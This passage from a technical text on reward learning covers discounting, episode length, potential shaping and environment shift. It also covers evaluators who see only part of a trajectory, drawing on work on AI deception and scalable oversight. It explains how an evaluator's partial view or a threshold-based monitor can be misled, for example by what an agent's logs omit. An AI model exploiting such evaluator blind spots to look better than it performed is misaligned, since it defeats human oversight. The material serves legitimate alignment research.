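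People may not discount at a constant rate. Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), often fits human behaviour better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. Someone can buy a gym membership (−1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two steps, they can go home instead for a reward of 0. From the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. But after buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a person who decides afresh at each step goes home.

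If the reward for exercising rises by 10 and the reward for enjoying the benefits falls by 15, the plan is still worth −1 − 6/2 + 15/3 = 1 from the start, so an evaluator who weighs whole episodes from the start makes the same choices. After buying, however, exercising is worth −6 + 15/2 = 1.5, so the same person now stays and exercises. With hyperbolic discounting, how reward is split across steps can change behaviour even if the evaluator and the agent discount in the same way, because the agent's preferences shift as time passes. Only exponential discounting rules out such shifts.

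### Clips of equal length, episodes of different length

Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it leaves a building. Adding 2 to every step turns this into +1:

| Behaviour | At −1 per step | At +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves after 4 steps | −4 | 4 |
| Leaves after 6 steps | −6 | 6 |
| Stays for 100 steps | −100 | 100 |

If evaluators compare only clips of five steps, the added constant raises every clip's total reward by 10 and changes no choice probability. But the robot's optimal policy is to go to the exit under the first reward and to stay inside for as long as possible under the second. Knox and colleagues use the same reversal to show that the usual model of preferences doesn't identify the optimal policy in tasks whose episodes vary in length. If all episodes have the same length, the added constant doesn't change the optimal policy.

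The common convention of normalising learned rewards to mean zero, which Christiano and colleagues followed, can make things worse. In this task, it would change the reward from −1 to 0 per step, so leaving would no longer affect the robot's total reward.

Knox and colleagues also construct tasks in which clips of a fixed length hide the better of two routes. In a version with simple numbers, a short route takes one step and costs 10, while a long route takes two steps and costs x for each. The evaluator compares single steps and makes no errors:

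| Cost per step on the long route | Comparison of single steps | Cost of the whole long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Long-route step preferred, −4 to −10 | 8 | Long |
| 6 | Long-route step preferred, −6 to −10 | 12 | Short |

The choices are identical, but the optimal policies differ. Longer clips don't remove the problem. For clips of n steps, Knox and colleagues give the long route n + 1 steps. If the short route has a total penalty of F and the long route has a penalty of x per step, the long route looks better in the clips when nx is less than F, but it is better only when (n + 1)x is less than F. The clips therefore mislead when x is between F/(n + 1) and F/n. For clips of 100 steps, these bounds differ by only about 1%, so the longer the clips are, the closer the two routes' total penalties must be for the clips to mislead.

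A noisy evaluator with β = 1 would distinguish the two cases in the table, choosing the long-route step 99.8% of the time in one and 98.2% in the other. But an added constant can't be detected from noisy choices. If each step costs 4 on the long route and 10 on the short one, adding 3 to every step raises the costs to 7 and 13. The difference is still 6, so the choice probabilities are the same. But the total cost rises from 8 to 14 on the long route and from 10 to 13 on the short one, which makes the short route optimal.

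This failure occurs in practice. Knox and colleagues report that in grid worlds with episodes of varying length, the usual model performed catastrophically without a stopgap they devised, with both simulated and human evaluators. They suggest that this problem may partly explain the common practice of forcing every episode to have the same length.

Comparing complete episodes of different lengths reveals the constant added to each step's reward. An evaluator with β = 1 prefers leaving after 4 steps to leaving after 6 steps 88% of the time if each step has a reward of −1, but only 12% of the time if each step has a reward of +1. The log-odds of this preference determine the constant exactly.

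Knox and colleagues instead model people as judging a clip by its regret, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best available one. A constant that makes the robot stay inside turns every step towards the exit into a mistake, so choices based on regret reveal the constant. They prove that an unlimited number of such choices always determines the optimal policies, and they find that regret predicts people's choices in a delivery game better than the sum of rewards does. The model assumes that people recognise good actions, which is less plausible where they have little expertise.

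### Cutting episodes short

Many training programs stop episodes at a time limit, and a planner with little computing power looks only a few steps ahead. Skalse and Abate's 2025 paper treats this limited lookahead as a kind of discounting, with a weight of 1 for the nearest steps and 0 for the rest. In both cases, the agent adds up rewards until some step m and ignores what follows. The sums under two return-equivalent rewards then differ by Φ(hₘ), which depends on what the agent has done up to step m.

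If the tea episode stops after one step, the agent compares p with q. With the machine that remembers the tea, the agent pours first, because 3 is more than 0. With p = −100 and q = 0, it also pours first, to avoid a loss that the second step would have cancelled.

Whether this matters depends on why the episode stops. If the time limit exists only to save computation, the agent can add a forecast of the remaining return at the cutoff. Under r′, the correct forecast is lower by Φ(hₘ), apart from the common constant, and this difference cancels the error in the partial sum. In the tea example, with best play, placing first then scores 3 and pouring first scores 1, whatever the split. An agent that treats the time limit as the end of the task leaves out this correction.

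If episodes can stop early, the stopped episodes are complete trajectories too, and evaluators need to compare them. If someone interrupts the agent after the first step half the time, placing first and planning to pour second has an expected return of p + (3 − p)/2, the same as with γ = 0.5. An agent with the rewards p = 0 and q = 3 then pours first, because its expected return is 2, compared with 1.5 for placing first. Choices between uninterrupted episodes can't show whether the evaluator wants the agent to pour first in this case.

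Designers who deliberately add potentials to speed up learning face the same problem if the last potential isn't zero. The leftover potential biases the total reward and can change the optimal policy, because the agent can influence which state it ends in. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this, as do Forbes and colleagues. Suppose the potential is 0.5 at the end of AB and 3 at the end of BA. The totals become 3.5 and 4, so the agent learns to steer towards the ending with the larger leftover.

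*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits the usual remedy, a potential of zero at every ending, to a 2017 paper by Grześ, but deliberately omits it. It accepts a biased reward in exchange for faster learning and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if an algorithm learns the potential, the designer has to impose the zero, because learning doesn't guarantee it. Small errors at the endings don't always change the optimal policy. In the tea example without chance, AB remains better than BA as long as BA's leftover exceeds AB's by less than 2.

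### Moving to a new environment

Engineers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulation, and use it in another. If only the probabilities change, return-equivalent rewards still give the same optimal policy. The proof at the start of this section requires only that the probabilities P(τ | π) add up to 1, so it holds in any environment that produces only trajectories whose returns the comparisons have fixed. If the pot works 40% of the time instead of 50%, attempting AB is worth 1.2 under every such reward, still more than BA's 1. If it works 30% of the time, the attempt is worth 0.9, so BA is better under every such reward.

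This guarantee doesn't cover trajectories that nobody compared. Suppose that in the new kitchen the cup tips over 1% of the time, which never happened before. The evaluator might consider this worth 0, but the fitted reward could assign it −500 without contradicting any of the evaluator's choices. The plan to place the cup and pour would then be worth 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 500 = −2.03, and the agent would choose BA. Even a tiny probability of tipping can change the optimal plan, because the data put no limit on the return assigned to a trajectory nobody compared. Constants that were harmless before can also matter, for example if the new environment lets the agent choose which kitchen to work in.

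The result is much more pessimistic for data that cannot rule out S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues show (Theorem 4.2) that for any true reward R₁, any two environments, and any target L(s, a), S′-redistribution in the first environment can turn R₁ into a reward R₂ whose expected value in the second environment is L(s, a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two. Such data therefore place no constraint on the expected rewards of those actions in the new environment.

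The unreliable pot shows how this works. Let x be the return of a successful attempt and y the return of a failed one. Suppose a learner knows only that the attempt is worth 1.5 on average when the pot works half the time, and that someone then installs a pot that works 40% of the time. To make the attempt worth L with the new pot, one solves

0.5x + 0.5y = 1.5
0.4x + 0.6y = L

which gives x = 9 − 5L and y = 5L − 6. The true values x = 3 and y = 0 correspond to L = 1.2. But x = 59 and y = −56 fit the old average just as well and make the attempt worth −10, while x = −41 and y = 44 make it worth 10. The general proof is the same: two different probability distributions over outcomes give two independent equations, which always have a solution.

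The more alike the two pots are, the more extreme the solutions become. With a success rate of 49%, reaching −10 takes x = 576.5 and y = −573.5. This explains why two rewards that fit the same data can be at the greatest possible distance from each other after even a slight change in the transition probabilities, a result that Skalse and Abate (2024) call possibly surprising. As with discounting, a learner biased toward small rewards may avoid the extreme cases, but the protection comes from the learner's bias.

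Theorem 4.2 applies to anything one can compute from Q-values, including the behaviour of an optimal agent, but not to comparisons of trajectories that show what happened. If an evaluator with β = 1 prefers a full cup to a dry pot 95% of the time, then x − y = 3. Together with the average of 1.5, this leaves only x = 3 and y = 0. This information about luck allows the reward to work in the new environment, though it made no difference to the optimum in the old one.

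Regret-based choices lose this advantage. In Knox and colleagues' model for tasks with chance, an evaluator judges the decision and not its result, so a full cup and a dry pot are equally good if trying to pour was the right decision. Regret depends only on the differences between actions' expected values, so S′-redistribution leaves it unchanged and Theorem 4.2 applies. Regret-based choices solve the problem of varying episode lengths, but they no longer guarantee the right policy if the transition probabilities later change. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface. A designer who plans to use the reward elsewhere therefore has a reason to ask people to judge outcomes.

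Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If a reward can depend only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed between outcomes, so Q-values determine it completely. History-dependent rewards as defined here can't be restricted this way, because the history includes the state that the last action led to.

### Using the reward of a single step

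Some programs use step rewards without adding them up over a whole episode. Beam search, for example, may keep only the partial trajectories with the highest sums so far. If it keeps just one in the tea example, it again compares p with q. With the machine that remembers the tea, it discards "cup placed" after the first step, and the best trajectory it can still find is BA, which totals 1 instead of 3. Keeping two partial trajectories avoids this mistake, but in longer tasks the potential can push the best trajectory below any fixed number of others.

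A monitor that watches an agent and raises an alarm after a bad step has the same difficulty. Suppose it reacts to any step reward of −2 or less. The table shows the step at which each trajectory sets off the alarm:

| Step scores | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reward at the end | – | – | – | – |
| Machine that remembers the tea | – | – | Second | Second |
| p = −100, q = 0 | First | First | – | – |
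| Advantage under best play | Second | – | First | First |

The first three rows come from rewards that fit the choices equally well. In the third row, the monitor interrupts the best trajectory and lets the agent pour tea onto the table twice. Lowering the threshold doesn't help in general, since p can be arbitrarily low.

The last row doesn't depend on the split. Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantage doesn't change. A search program or monitor can therefore compute advantages from any of the return-equivalent rewards and get the same scores. Doing so requires a good forecast of how the episode will continue, and the scores change when the environment does. A monitor that waits for the total needs no forecast, but it gets the total too late to prevent anything.

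### Which changes matter

Except where noted, the table below covers Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories with known β. The third column refers to an agent that maximises the undiscounted total in the original environment.

| Change to the reward | Do comparisons reveal it? | Does it change the optimum? | When the answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant added to every total | No | No | – |
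| Separate constant for each start state | Only if some pairs have different start states | No | It can if the agent chooses where to start |
| History potential with the same value at every ending | No | No | It can if the agent discounts, stops early, or uses single-step rewards |
| History potential with different values at the endings | Yes | It can | Not if the agent cannot influence the expected end value |
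| Same amount added to every step | Only if compared trajectories differ in length | It can | Not if all episodes have the same length |
| All rewards multiplied by a positive number | Yes, but not if β is unknown | No | It can if the objective includes a penalty or bonus |
| Totals changed but their order kept | Yes, but not if choices are noiseless | It can | Not if outcomes don't depend on chance |
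| Reward moved between outcomes of one action, with the same average | Yes | No | It can if the probabilities change |
| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | Yes, if they change differences between totals | No | It can in a new environment, or if training stops short of the optimum |
| Any change to a trajectory nobody has compared | No | It can | Not if the agent cannot produce that trajectory |

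## Evaluators who see only part of a trajectory

The results so far assume that evaluators see the whole trajectory. In practice, a camera may cover only part of a kitchen, or a user may read a program's log without watching what the program did. Comparisons then no longer determine the returns up to a common constant, and return functions that fit the same comparisons can have different optimal policies.

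Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such an evaluator by giving her beliefs. After an observation o, meaning whatever she saw of the episode, she assigns a probability b(τ | o) to each trajectory τ. She then judges o by its belief-averaged return:

Ḡ(o) = Σ b(τ | o) · G(τ), summed over all trajectories τ

Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages in place of the returns. Her beliefs may be right or wrong. It is a strong assumption that she computes an average at all, and Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic for actual humans.

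Suppose the tea evaluator arrives late, sees only the second action, and thinks both first actions are equally likely. If she sees the agent place the cup, the trajectory was AA or BA, with an average return of 0.5. If she sees it pour, the trajectory was AB or BB, with an average return of 1.5. With β = 1, she prefers pouring 73% of the time. A learner can get only this probability from her choices, which is not enough to determine the four returns.

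### What her choices leave open

Two matrices describe the problem. The belief matrix M has a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, and its entries are the probabilities b(τ | o). (Lang and colleagues call it B, but here B is an action.) For the tea evaluator it is:

| She sees | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pouring | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

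Multiplying M by the list of returns G gives the belief-averaged returns.

The matrix Γ turns rewards into returns. It has a row for each trajectory and a column for each number in the reward function. Each entry counts how many times that number is added to the trajectory's return, with any discounting applied. In the paper, rewards depend only on the state, so each column corresponds to a state. If the tea example gives a separate reward for each action at each step, Γ is the matrix of zeros and ones from the least-squares fit.

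Theorem 5.2 of the paper says that a return function G̃ produces the same choice probabilities as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker M ∩ im Γ

and c is a constant. The kernel, ker M, contains every return function that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. The image, im Γ, contains every return function that some allowed reward can produce. The remaining ambiguity consists of the functions that meet both conditions.

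The proof uses the log-odds of her choices, which give the differences between belief-averaged returns. G̃ and G therefore fit the same choices if and only if all their averages differ by the same constant c. Each row of M adds up to 1, and subtracting c from every return subtracts c from every average, so G′ = G̃ − G − c averages to zero under every belief. Allowed rewards can produce G̃, G and the constant, so an allowed reward can also produce G′. If the evaluator sees everything, M is the identity matrix, its kernel contains only zero, and the earlier result for complete trajectories follows.

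For the tea, G′ averages to zero if its value for AA is the negative of its value for BA, and its value for AB is the negative of its value for BB. With a history-dependent reward, two numbers u and v are therefore free, apart from the constant:

AA = −u, BA = 1 + u, AB = 3 + v, BB = −v

With separate rewards per step, G′ must also satisfy AA + BB = AB + BA. This forces v = −u and leaves one free number. The theorem assumes that an allowed reward can produce the true returns, which is false for the tea under this restriction. But the closest totals that separate rewards can produce, 1, 2, 0 and 1, have the same belief averages as the true ones, so they can serve as the starting point. (This evaluator's choices therefore cannot reveal that the reward needs a memory.) All four rows below predict her choices perfectly:

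| Returns | AA | AB | BA | BB | Average for placing | Average for pouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| History-dependent, u = 0 and v = −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Separate rewards, closest to the truth | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Separate rewards, shifted by u = 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

AB is best in the first and third rows, and BB in the other two. Either way, the choice between AB and BB remains undetermined, and an agent that chooses BB earns 0 instead of 3. This ambiguity affects the totals, unlike a history potential, which cancels out.

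If the steps have separate rewards, her choices at least show that pouring beats placing by 1 at the second step, whatever came first. If the reward depends on history, her choices show only that the advantage of pouring after placing and the advantage of pouring after pouring add up to 2. The true advantages are 3 and −1.

### Losing the help of a Markov reward

A history-dependent reward can produce any return function, so the second condition in the theorem excludes nothing, and the ambiguity is the whole kernel of M.

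The size of the kernel is easy to calculate if each trajectory always looks the same to the evaluator and she considers only trajectories that match what she saw. An observation that k trajectories could have produced then leaves k − 1 numbers free. If an evaluator misses only the first action in a twenty-step episode with two actions and one physical state, every observation fits two trajectories, which leaves 524,288 numbers free in total. If each step had its own separate reward, only one number would be free. When the reward is unrestricted, a single pair of trajectories that look alike to her is enough to make the returns ambiguous.

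One of the paper's software-installation examples illustrates this problem. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then stop or try to install NumPy, a Python library. With default logging, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails. With verbose logging, it also reports success, in a long message that the evaluator would rather not read. She sees only the log, so stopping after Python looks the same to her as successfully installing NumPy with default logging. When she sees that log, she assigns probability d to the successful installation. She can tell all other trajectories apart.

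Suppose that the reward depends only on the state. The totals then satisfy

(Python, then stop) + (NumPy fails at once) = (Python, then NumPy fails) + (stop at once)

because both sides contain the same states. Her choices determine three of these totals, so the fourth, for stopping after Python, follows. Let Python be worth x and a failure −1, with stopping at once worth 0. Then stopping after Python is worth (x − 1) + 0 − (−1) = x. If d = 0.9 and the ambiguous log has an average of x + 4.5, a quiet success must be worth x + 5, because 0.1x + 0.9(x + 5) = x + 4.5. No ambiguity remains.

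If the reward may depend on the history, a failure can reduce the total by a different amount when Python is already working, and the equation no longer has to hold. Totals of x + 9 for stopping and x + 4 for a quiet success also average x + 4.5, so they fit all her choices. An agent trained on them would never try to install NumPy. The missing total had come from the Markov assumption, as did the total for BB when nobody had compared that trajectory. That assumption gave the wrong total in the tea example, but it gives the right one here because the researchers wrote a Markov reward.

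Another of their examples relies on the Markov assumption less obviously. An agent passes out of view into one of two hidden states. After a short absence, the evaluator thinks one state is more likely, and after a long absence she thinks they are equally likely. If each hidden state always has the same reward, the two absences give two different equations in two unknowns. But if the reward may depend on the history, the same state can be worth different amounts in a short and a long absence, so the two equations contain four unknown totals.

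### Modelling what the evaluator saw

Lang and colleagues tested whether including the evaluator's beliefs in the formula helps. They fitted one reward per state to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator with known beliefs, then computed the optimal policy for the fitted reward. They did this in four settings, two for each of two installation tasks, once with the correct belief matrix and once as if she had seen everything. Using the correct matrix gave the true optimum in three of the four settings, while assuming she had seen everything gave it in none.

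The NumPy task shows why ignoring her view fails. An attempt succeeds half the time, and the verbose message costs 1. Measured from the value of Python alone, the options are worth:

| Option after Python | True value | As she sees it, d = 0.9 | As she sees it, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A learner that takes the evaluator's choices at face value picks the option that looks best to her. The agent stops when she is optimistic about quiet logs and uses verbose logging when she is sceptical. With the correct belief matrix, it uses default logging in both cases.

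In the other task, ambiguity remains even with a Markov reward. Modelling the evaluator's view failed in one of that task's two settings, and the paper attributes its success in the other to luck. The theorem therefore explains only two of the three successes, and both depend on the Markov reward. If the fit had allowed a separate reward for every history, the result would have depended on which of the many rewards that fit the data was found in training.

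Modelling the evaluator's partial view can even make the learned rewards less accurate. Suppose two options look alike to her and are equally good, and a third is better. A learner that takes her choices at face value correctly ranks the third option first. A learner that models her view can infer only the average value of the first two, so it may rate one of them far above the third and the other far below.

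An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would not cause this problem. If she knew that the agent always places the cup first, she could infer from seeing it pour that the trajectory was AB. Lang and colleagues prove that the average of such an evaluator's judgments equals the policy's true value, but they consider this case unrealistic.

### Beliefs that nobody knows exactly

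The obvious objection is that a designer rarely knows what an evaluator believes. The paper concedes that beliefs differ from person to person, and that in a complex environment people don't form beliefs about complete trajectories at all. Its reply is that the belief matrix need not be exactly right. If the correct matrix leaves no ambiguity, Theorem 5.4 bounds the error in the inferred returns by

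‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where ρ limits the error in the assumed matrix and must be small enough, and Q depends on the correct matrix and on which rewards are allowed.

A blurred view of a trajectory preserves the information in principle, but when the blur is strong, a tiny error in the assumed beliefs can reverse the answer. Suppose an evaluator watches AB and BA through a steamed-up window and identifies each correctly with probability q. Her belief-averaged returns for the two differ by 2(2q − 1), so a learner that knows q can divide the measured difference by 2q − 1 to recover the true difference of 2. If q is 2/3 and the learner assumes 0.65, its estimate is about 2.2. If q is 0.51 and the learner assumes 0.49, its estimate is −2, and it wrongly concludes that BA is better.

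The reply also leaves out the main difficulty with history-dependent rewards. The theorem requires that no ambiguity remains, but if the reward is unrestricted, some ambiguity remains whenever two trajectories always look alike to the evaluator.

A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as how scary a children's story is. A trajectory's return is a weighted sum of its features, and the evaluator applies the same weights to the features she believes it has. The returns need not come from a per-step reward. Suppose the designer knows each trajectory's true features and the features the evaluator believes are present after each observation, but not the weights. The evaluator's ratings of the observations then determine every return if each trajectory's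 true feature list is a linear combination of her believed feature lists.

Suppose a designer assumes that only two features matter in the tea example: tea in a cup, which only AB has, and a cup set down in spilled tea, which only BA has. The late evaluator thinks that pouring had a one-half probability of producing tea in a cup, and that placing had the same probability of producing a cup in spilled tea. If she rates pouring at 1.5 and placing at 0.5, the features must be worth 3 and 1, which gives the correct totals for all four trajectories. The designer's assumption that AA and BB are worth nothing provides the information missing from her ratings. The method also requires numerical ratings, which Lang and Forré assume in their main results. Her choices alone would show only that the two features differ in value by 2, which leaves open whether tea in a cup is better than nothing.

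The designer need not know the evaluator's exact features either. Lang and Forré say that one model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the other can. If a model covers the evaluator's true model and leaves no ambiguity about the returns, any weights that fit the ratings give the true returns. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the true model but may leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but they have not yet tested this.

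### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

The learner may also be uncertain about what happened. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that receives only noisy observations of a hidden state. It estimates the probability of each hidden state with a learned, imperfect model of the environment and fits a Bradley-Terry reward using these estimates. The reward is Markov in the hidden state, but its expected value depends on the history because two histories that end in the same observation can make different hidden states likely.

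Their bound on the error in the reward has three parts. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The other two parts come from errors in the estimated beliefs and from regularisation, a term added to keep the calculation stable when the data barely distinguish some rewards. More comparisons don't directly reduce either. With the paper's choice of regularisation, these two parts together grow with the square root of the belief error when that error is small, so halving their sum requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. The actual error may be smaller than the bound.

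Belief errors can also build up during an episode, since each estimate starts from the previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays below the error added at each step divided by 1 − α, where

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action from different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1. The proof requires α to be below 1, and at α = 0.9 errors can grow to ten times their one-step size. A hidden state that records whether the cup is on the table fails this requirement, because the cup stays where it is, which makes κ_P 0 and α at least 1. The guarantee therefore excludes perfectly reliable memories, which many history-dependent rewards need.

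### Showing some trajectories in full

Lang and colleagues also mention an approach that relies less on beliefs, which combines partial views with some full ones that are harder to obtain. If the late evaluator also compares her partial views with full recordings of AB and BA, her choices determine the totals of both, and the averages she has already revealed then determine the totals of BB and AA. With separate rewards per step, one full recording is enough, even in the twenty-step episode where she misses only the first action. In that episode, an unrestricted history-dependent reward requires 524,288 full recordings, one for each pair of trajectories that she cannot tell apart.
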